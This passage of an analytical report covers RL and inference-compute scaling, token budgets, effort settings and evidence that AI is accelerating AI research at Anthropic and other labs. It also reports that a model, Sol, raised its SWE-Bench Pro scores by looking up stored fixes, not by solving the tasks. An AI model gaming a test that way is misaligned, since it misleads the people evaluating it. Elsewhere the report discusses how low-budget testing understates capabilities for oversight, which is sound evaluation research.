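
The overall trend also hid sudden changes in particular skills. In Craftax, agents trained with up to 10¹⁴ FLOP rarely entered a dungeon, where they could make further progress. With three times more compute, they learned to enter it, and they fought fewer enemies because they no longer needed to. During this change, a smaller agent temporarily overtook a larger one.

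Zheng and colleagues suggest that the smaller agent could reuse capacity it had devoted to fighting, and that it saw more of the game for the same compute. They argue from this case that some environments may not have a scaling law. The case matters for oversight because a smooth overall score can hide a new skill that appears over a narrow range of compute.

### How far the results apply to leading models

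These experiments are all small by the standards of leading developers. ScaleRL's longest run used about as many chip-hours as *DeepSeek-R1* reports for R1-Zero, but on a much smaller model. The cluster that xAI used for Grok 4 could supply that many chip-hours in half an hour. The largest game-playing run used about 300,000 times less compute than DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

At any scale, a percentage score must eventually flatten, but the model may still be improving on harder problems that the test leaves out. ScaleRL's 65% ceiling is a limit for one model, trained in one way and tested on one set of problems.

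How much the base model limits RL is less certain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compared how a model answered 240 questions before and after RL. Across 16 attempts per question, the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at that question. Some of those strategies may have been rare in the original model rather than new.

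The researchers also counted the problems that a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On most math tests, RL raised the success rate for a single attempt but reduced the number of problems solved at least once. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, RL raised both the single-attempt success rate, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once, from 34% to 51%.

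The chess study's results were similarly mixed. On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced mistakes. For the larger chess models, more RL hardly changed the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, while more pre-training often raised it. RL can therefore extend what a model does in practice, but better pre-training may more reliably widen the range of problems it can solve at all.

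Gains in one subject also may not spread to others. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics barely helped with programming and science questions and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. This supports Ord's expectation that RL will produce narrower jumps than pre-training did. But leading developers train on many subjects, so their models may improve more broadly than these experiments suggest.

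None of the studies directly compared RL and inference scaling on one model, so they don't settle whether RL's slope is half that of inference. But they weaken the case for treating the halved slope as a general rule. Epoch AI noted that ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. An improvement of that size would be enough to close the gap Ord found, although the comparison used much less compute than o1 and o3 did.

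The steepness values also differ widely. OpenAI's scores for o1 and o3 rise from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of compute. If they follow an S-shaped curve that starts at GPT-4o's 12% and has a ceiling of 100%, B is about 0.4. At that steepness, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes about 100,000 times more compute, compared with about ten times more at ScaleRL's B of 1.92.

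This comparison is rough because OpenAI used a different test, and its chart combined two models that may have differed in more than RL compute. The ScaleRL study kept the model and training problems fixed and tested on problems similar to those in training. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the shallow slope in OpenAI's charts isn't inherent to RL.

A steeper curve also reaches its ceiling sooner. Once a ScaleRL run has used ten times the compute at its midpoint, it has almost nothing left to gain from compute alone. To improve further, the developer needs a better base model, longer attempts, new problems or a better method, and the first two can be expensive. The experiments support Ord's claim that increasing RL compute alone brings sharply diminishing returns. They offer much less support for his estimate that a GPT-level step takes a million times more RL compute, because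 that estimate depends on the slope staying constant over six orders of magnitude, and none of the language-model runs came close to covering that range.

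## How much capability a larger inference budget buys

A model can also do more without further training if it is given more inference compute for a task. If the gain is large, it matters for oversight, because a model that looked harmless in tests could show new abilities when a user with more money gave it a larger budget, even if RL training had stopped producing improvements.

### Budgets beyond those used in training

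How much a larger inference budget improves a model's capability depends partly on compute extrapolation, which is whether the model keeps improving when it gets more compute per task than it had in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) introduces the term and gives the example of a model that never reasoned for more than 100,000 tokens during RL training. More tokens might help that model only up to 100,000, or they might keep helping at a million or even a billion.

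The method has to be the same in training and in use, so o1's gain from a vote among 64 attempts doesn't count.

A few very long training tasks could make the comparison misleading, because a model learns little from any one task. Tillman therefore measures from a level of compute per task, N, chosen so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. Two numbers then describe what happens beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which extra compute stops helping. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with the trend below it:

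score at compute C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

Here f is a curve fitted to the model's scores up to N. A slope of 1 means the earlier trend continues, and a slope of 0 means the model gains nothing beyond N.

In an invented example, N corresponds to 100,000 tokens. The model scores 50% with that budget, and up to that point its score had risen ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in tokens.

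| Tokens per task | Score if the trend continued | Actual score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% | |
| 1 million | 60% | 55% | 0.5 |
| 10 million | 70% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 100 million | 80% | 60% | 0.33 |

The model's score stops rising at 10 million tokens, which is 100 times N (100,000 tokens). Testing the model only at N would underestimate its score by ten points.

Tillman suspects that real ceilings may often be 1,000 to a million times N, or may not exist. Tillman expects the highest ones in subjects such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can easily recognize small steps towards a solution.

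According to Tillman, early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not go beyond their training budgets, and developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some subjects. R1-Zero's jump in accuracy when DeepSeek allowed longer training attempts is consistent with this. More direct evidence of a recent change comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which reported in March 2026 that many earlier models soon stopped improving on cybersecurity tasks because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, leading models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

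This doesn't establish that the newer models went beyond their training. Outsiders don't know how much compute developers spend on each training task, and the newer models may have trained on longer tasks. Either way, a tester has to find out whether a model keeps improving.

Tillman expects compute extrapolation to make it much harder to test for dangerous capabilities. If gains stopped at N, a tester who allowed that much compute could see nearly everything that longer reasoning would add, but if gains continue past N, no budget is obviously large enough. Tillman also expects compute extrapolation to make the most impressive capabilities advance faster.

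### From 2.5 million to 50 million tokens

In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time horizons of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks under different token limits. AISI's horizons are stricter than METR's because they require an 80% chance of success instead of 50%.

Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million per task lengthened the frontier time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. On around 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only with 10 million tokens or more.

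These are large increases for models that had no new training. According to the technology news site The Decoder, horizons measured at 2.5 million tokens had been doubling every 67 to 91 days. A sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, so giving existing models up to 20 times as many tokens extended the horizon by about as much as six to eight months of new releases did at the 2.5-million-token limit.

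At 50 million tokens, the doubling time was only 40 to 50 days, because newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do. Testing with a low token limit can therefore underestimate current ability and the speed of progress. Both trends come from about a year of releases and one kind of task, so they are a poor basis for long-range forecasts.

The larger budget was also less efficient. The token limit rose 20-fold but the horizon only sevenfold, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work nearly tripled. At that rate, a horizon ten times longer would take about 35 times as many tokens. Ord has likewise observed that tenfold longer horizons took more than ten times the tokens. In Greenblatt's terms, most of the larger budget went to larger tasks, and the rest to using more tokens per hour of work.

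Even so, the larger budget may be cheap compared with human labor. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, 50 million tokens cost $50, far less than a skilled person would charge for 14 hours of work.

AISI also looked at the fewest tokens any agent needed for each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, although individual tasks varied a lot. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier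 models could not.

### Where more tokens stop helping

Larger budgets help much less on some tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger budgets than usual on five tests. Their technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, is behind much of AISI's study. They ran every model on each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and it summarized its earlier work when its memory filled up.

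The table gives the average gain beyond the usual budget. Because some budgets rose much more than others, the last column converts each gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget, in tokens | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
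| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving when they reached the budget limit. The total gain was small, but the budget rose by little more than a third. On HealthBench, every model's score leveled off within the usual budget, and 600 times more tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because it is based on only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. The two oldest models leveled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

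McFadyen and colleagues also included results from AISI's cybersecurity tests, which covered models up to Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026. All ten models tested on the main set of 71 tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Five models attempted The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress at a low level and Mythos Preview at a high one, while the other three were still improving.

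The newer models mainly solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. They used fewer tokens on four of the six tests in this comparison, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

Some of the measured gain comes from trying many answers. A run counted as a success if any submission was right, even when the model couldn't identify which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions multiplied the score by 2.0 when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and by 1.4 when they didn't. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered results on most tests, especially HealthBench.

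How realistic it is to allow repeated tries with feedback depends on the task. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, so this is a fair test of hacking ability. It is less realistic for hard factual questions, because the person asking often can't tell which of several answers is right.

The evidence that tests with low inference budgets understate what a model can do is strong for cybersecurity, fairly strong for mathematics and expert questions, and weak for medical advice. On SWE-Bench Pro, the larger published budgets already capture nearly all the gain that McFadyen and colleagues could find, though using the tokens differently might yield more.

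Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in June 2026 that people should judge models by what they can do at each level of spending. A single score can hide the fact that one model is better for $1 and another for $1,000. Safety testers need to know how models perform at $1,000 even if few customers will ever pay that much.

Testing at many budgets costs more. Running AISI's 71 cybersecurity tasks five times each takes up to 18 billion tokens per model when each attempt is limited to 50 million tokens, compared with less than a billion when the limit is 2.5 million. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks. It is also working on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but has not yet shown that such forecasts work. It warns that as token prices fall, more people will be able to afford large budgets, so a model's practical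 abilities may grow after the original tests.

### Why the highest effort setting isn't always best

Customers often control inference compute through an effort setting, which ranges from none or low to a maximum. Unlike a token limit, which only stops an agent, an effort setting changes how the agent works. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared these settings in eight models on four tests.

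More effort usually raised the average score. The table shows success rates in percent for Sol and Luna, the strongest and weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models in the study.

| Test | Sol, low | Sol, high | Sol, extra high | Luna, low | Luna, high | Luna, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 75.7 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.0 | 92.3 | 93.1 | 81.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
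| Terminal-Bench | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 59.1 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 56.8 |

Averages can hide failures on particular tasks. When Sun and colleagues raised Sol's effort from high to extra high on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Each of the eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest.

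Luck could explain much of this, because the researchers ran each of these tasks only once per setting. If a model had an 80% chance of solving any task at either setting, it would succeed at the lower setting and fail at the higher one 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), producing about 14 such reversals in 89 tasks. Sun and colleagues checked their result against another dataset with four runs per task and found reversals at rates comparable to chance. Their results show that a single run at the higher setting can fail where one at the lower setting succeeded, but not that the extra reasoning caused the failure.

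On the 113 long software tasks in the same dataset, Luna solved 2.8% at low effort and 70.6% at extra-high effort, with up to two attempts at each setting. The average cost rose from about 3 cents to about 43 cents. Luna went from nearly useless to fairly capable on these tasks for about 15 times the cost. Sol, which was already good at low effort, rose from 59.6% to 79.9%.

Some apparent gains from higher effort may come from looking up existing answers. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a project's stored history can contain the correct fix. Sol looked up this fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high, while its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate was 59.1% at both settings. The comparison used only 44 tasks, but it suggests that Sol's whole gain came from looking up fixes.

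Even on tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On one set of easy tasks, Luna made 21.5 calls on average without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost more than four times as much without reasoning.

A cheaper policy is to begin at low effort and retry at the highest setting only after a failure. Compared with always using the highest setting, this raised Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut costs by 17.4%. It works only if the user has a reliable way to know that the first attempt failed.

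Two other studies from late 2026 found tasks on which more effort didn't help. *CaveBench* (2026) asked models to work out physical mechanisms from images. On 200 questions, Sol's accuracy rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high, while a Gemini model's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's accuracy on driven pendulums rose from 40% to 100%, but its accuracy on a task about stress in transparent materials fell from 70% to 50%. Accuracy may fall because a model that examines more details in an image has more chances to misread one.

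In *LOLPlay* (2026), models played the video game League of Legends in real time. GPT-6 Astra completed 9, 9 and 6 of 36 tasks at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Sol completed 5, 4 and 4, and a DeepSeek model 2, 1 and 0. The differences between effort levels are only a few tasks, and the experiment didn't isolate the effect of delay, but long reasoning is an obvious handicap when the game continues while the model reasons.

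AISI's curves could not have shown such losses. Once any submission in a run was correct, the task counted as solved at every larger budget, so the curve could only rise or stay level. This is a reasonable way for testers of dangerous capabilities to find out what a model can do at its best. But they should try several effort settings, because a single run at the maximum may miss something the model can do at a lower setting.

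### How many large budgets the chips can support

One person can raise a budget 20-fold overnight, but there aren't enough chips for everyone to do so. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The capacity to run agents has grown faster than computing capacity, 4.6-fold compared with 2.6-fold, according to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

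If agent capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year and the number of tasks stayed the same, every task could have 20 times as many tokens in about two years. At 2.6-fold a year, this would take a little over three years. It would take longer if the number of users or tasks grew.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the new chips could run at once. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye started with forecasts of memory shipments from 2025 through 2027. They worked out how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or equivalents, this memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run.

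With today's most capable models, the chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so this is equivalent to about 33 million to 167 million agents running at once. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once.

Expensive tasks may need many agents working together. The table divides the estimate for the most capable models by the number of agents on each task. In the last column, only 20% of the compute is available, the share that Li and Bye conservatively assume for paid use.

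| Agents on each task | Tasks at once with all the chips | Tasks at once with 20% of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 million to 167 million | 7 million to 33 million |
| 100 | 330,000 to 1.7 million | 67,000 to 330,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,300 to 17,000 | 670 to 3,300 |

These are estimates of what the hardware could do. Data centers may take longer to build than the chips take to make, and no single company controls all the hardware. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers don't use most of the world's AI compute, although OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world total.

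Demand may also use up the new capacity before budgets can grow. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of inference compute. A shortage would prevent many customers from getting large budgets, but a developer could still reserve chips for its own work. With a tenth of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate, it could run at least 330 projects of 10,000 agents each, some of which could be AI research.

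## Whether progress slowed in 2026, and what AI-run research contributed

Ord and You expected RL compute to grow more slowly once it made up a large share of training compute, and Ord expected this to slow AI progress. But progress sped up in 2026 on the broadest measures available, and researchers disagree about why. The cause matters for takeoff because the gains from a one-time improvement in training methods run out, while AI systems that speed up their own development might keep doing so.

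### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

It is hard to measure progress over several years with one benchmark. The models of 2026 get nearly everything right on tests that were hard for o1, and the models of 2023 would score close to zero on the newest tests. The ECI therefore combines many tests, using a method that Epoch AI developed with researchers from Google DeepMind. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

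expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks and finds the values of C, D and s that fit them best. Here is an invented example with two benchmarks, where s is 0.1 for both:

| Model's capability | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 150 | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 170 |
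|---|---|---|
| 140 | 27% | 5% |
| 150 | 50% | 12% |
| 160 | 73% | 27% |
| 170 | 88% | 50% |

Epoch AI's index gives comparable scores to two models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models took both tests. Its units are arbitrary, since Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A claim that progress on the index has sped up therefore assumes that a ten-point gain near 130 is as much progress as a ten-point gain near 170, which nobody can check directly.

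According to the news site Aigazine, the index uses each model's best result across all settings. A model can score higher because its developer lets it reason for longer, so the index reflects both training and inference.

### The 2026 scores and the forecast slowdown

Epoch AI estimated that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that, though it warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also noted that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. With more data, Epoch AI estimated a rise of 14 points a year since o1's release in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

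Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the change, but RL training and longer reasoning arrived together, so the index can't show how much each contributed. Epoch AI also tested four separate measures of capability and found an acceleration in several, but not all. It cautioned that progress may have sped up less on work whose results are harder to check.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. The earlier trend of 14 points a year would have put the best score at about 168, so the gain of about 20 points left the best models about five months ahead of that trend. This is a rough comparison of two models, and Epoch AI revises old scores as new results come in, but a slowdown large enough to matter would probably still be visible.

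The result counts against a stronger version of the argument, in which progress since o1 came mostly from multiplying a small RL budget. It doesn't refute Ord, who expected only a little slowing in 2026, or You, who acknowledged that better data and algorithms might keep progress fast.

Figures that Anthropic published in December allow a rough test of that version. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), discussed pre-training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before any RL (lower is better). The table, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), pairs the loss of some OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index.

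| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had much better pre-training than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. o1 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher, so reasoning training and the longer answers it made useful raised the score more than GPT-4.5's better pre-training did.

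OpenAI described o3 as using about ten times as much training compute as o1, and o3 scored 6.5 points higher. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, three such steps a year add about 20 points. If it grows only fourfold a year, as You expected once RL's share was large, the gain is about 4 points. The actual gain in the year to November 2026 was about 20 points, so either RL compute was still growing very quickly or other improvements produced most of the gain. The 6.5 points also include OpenAI's other improvements between o1 and o3, so RL compute may have contributed less than these estimates assume.

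Outsiders can't tell which, because the leading American developers haven't published how they divided training compute in 2026. xAI said it had reached parity between RL and pre-training in mid-2025. Ord thought in February 2026 that other developers could still increase RL tenfold before reaching parity.

The best new information is about total compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The models below that threshold include some that set new records. The threshold is only about 30 times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V3, which was low for 2024. A developer that can set records with this little compute has room for larger runs. RL's compute use hadn't yet become a tight limit on Anthropic's progress,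 whatever its share of the total.

Pre-training has also kept improving. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 noted a large fall in pre-training loss for the November one. Ord's case for a slowdown depends on further gains having to come from RL and inference, so it is weaker if pre-training still offers large gains.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

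METR published the most detailed outside study of the acceleration on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

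METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. AP (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is broader than what METR measured because many valuable tasks aren't well specified.

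Most of the published evidence comes from AECI, which Anthropic can also calculate for unreleased models. METR's estimates varied with the analysis:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025 compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

According to the main estimate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. The new rate is about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15.

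METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the later rise was the scores catching up with those abilities. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so including the competitors' inflated scores hides some of the acceleration. Epoch AI's data give a similar figure for the whole industry, since 20 points in a year is about 1.4 times the earlier 14.

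Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9. One large jump with Mythos, a new and more capable family of Anthropic models, and otherwise the old pace of progress could explain the results from the released models alone. Mowshowitz thought the unreleased models ruled this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos fit well if the slope afterwards was also 1.63 times steeper.

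A later data point supports a lasting change in slope. In *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread on Kaplan's post, Lifland noted that one of Anthropic's internal models had an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model. He compared this gap with the jump from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Another commenter calculated that a model continuing at the pace of those two releases would have reached about 185 by mid-November, so the fast trend had held for a few more weeks after METR's study.

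Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR could check this against Anthropic's internal figures for training compute in each area, which outsiders can't see. McCandlish's statement about training runs is consistent with METR's conclusion but gives no growth rate.

METR is less certain about how much AI contributed. It guessed that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier rate, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times that rate.

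Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this figure. METR states at the top of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep its confidential information from speeding up competitors. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

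METR's more worrying forecast depends on similar judgments. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, according to Globaia. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

### Anthropic's own reports to the public

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97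 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at that point. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, under the policy, acceleration is dramatic if capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study or see the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already met it.

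METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR had also found problems with the previous risk report, in which Anthropic argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but objected to the evidence for it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as negative. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. By November, METR thought this speedup was happening.

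### How much help a doubling would take

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra worked through the calculation. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on algorithms, so better algorithms alone can double overall progress only if they improve about two to three times as fast as before. If chips for experiments matter as much as labor does, the increase in labor has to be the square of the increase in speed:

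2² = 4 and 3² = 9

Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labor. Cotra's final estimate was about tenfold, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic staff have informally put the benefit of the company's internal models at about twelvefold.

METR's July figures give a lower estimate. METR (2026) looked at what it means if Anthropic's staff produce eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding and nothing else sped up, one standard formula gives:

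8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

On Cotra's assumptions, 2.8 times as much labor would make algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, which is well short of a doubling. AI's help with designing experiments, analyzing results and choosing what to do next could explain the difference, and so could stronger models since July. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them, a problem METR raised about Anthropic's earlier survey.

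Anthropic also estimated, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26% took people no time and the rest went no faster, the same work would finish 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. That speedup is too small to explain a doubling by itself, but AI also helps with work that people lead, and cheap AI labor lets a company take on projects it would otherwise have skipped. The increase over those six months is probably more important than the level.

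In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that the METR report had convinced him that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected. He drew a weaker conclusion about what would follow. Extra labor had apparently produced a large speed-up, which was evidence against the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent one. But the shortage could still slow progress later, and some new algorithms may work only with more training compute than developers have.

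### Different accounts from Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind found no comparable speed-up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) states in its headings that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remain involved while AI automates some parts. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It adds that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that Argon scored above trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

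Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's senior leaders, gave a different emphasis in an interview published on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI could contribute a lot to a model without speeding up the lab's overall progress, for example if it only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The lab's practices may also have changed since the report. The October finding is better evidence because it draws on measurements, but it could soon be out of date.

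OpenAI's data show that its researchers use AI heavily, but the effect on research progress is less clear. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that coding agents were helping researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with those measures. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, read further figures that OpenAI published in November as evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers' token use had grown about tenfold since July, and code changed per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. If AI labor were the main cause of acceleration, one would expect a similar acceleration at OpenAI, since its models are not far behind Anthropic's.

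An experiment count is an imperfect measure of research, because agents might help people choose better experiments or learn more from each one. But one would also expect a flat count if chips for experiments had become the limit. To distinguish these cases, OpenAI would have to report how much compute each experiment used and how often experiments led to improvements it kept.

### Explanations that remain

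**Better RL training** could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration without any feedback from AI labor. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration in the ECI around o1 came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic showed no such change in 2024. Its rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, about as much as OpenAI's had, and then stayed roughly constant. Nobody had credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents weren't good enough at the time. Perhaps Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale RL a year later.

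Kaplan's figures partly fit this account. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, and their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, thus gained 7 points over its predecessor, less than half the gap between GPT-4o and o1, so Anthropic may have had more to gain from RL later. But METR saw Anthropic's internal RL data and still judged that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, though it agreed that other factors had contributed at the start.

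An industry's growth rate can rise even when no company's does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of OpenAI's revenue growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so that their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Similarly, the best score on an index can start rising faster when a faster-improving developer takes the lead.

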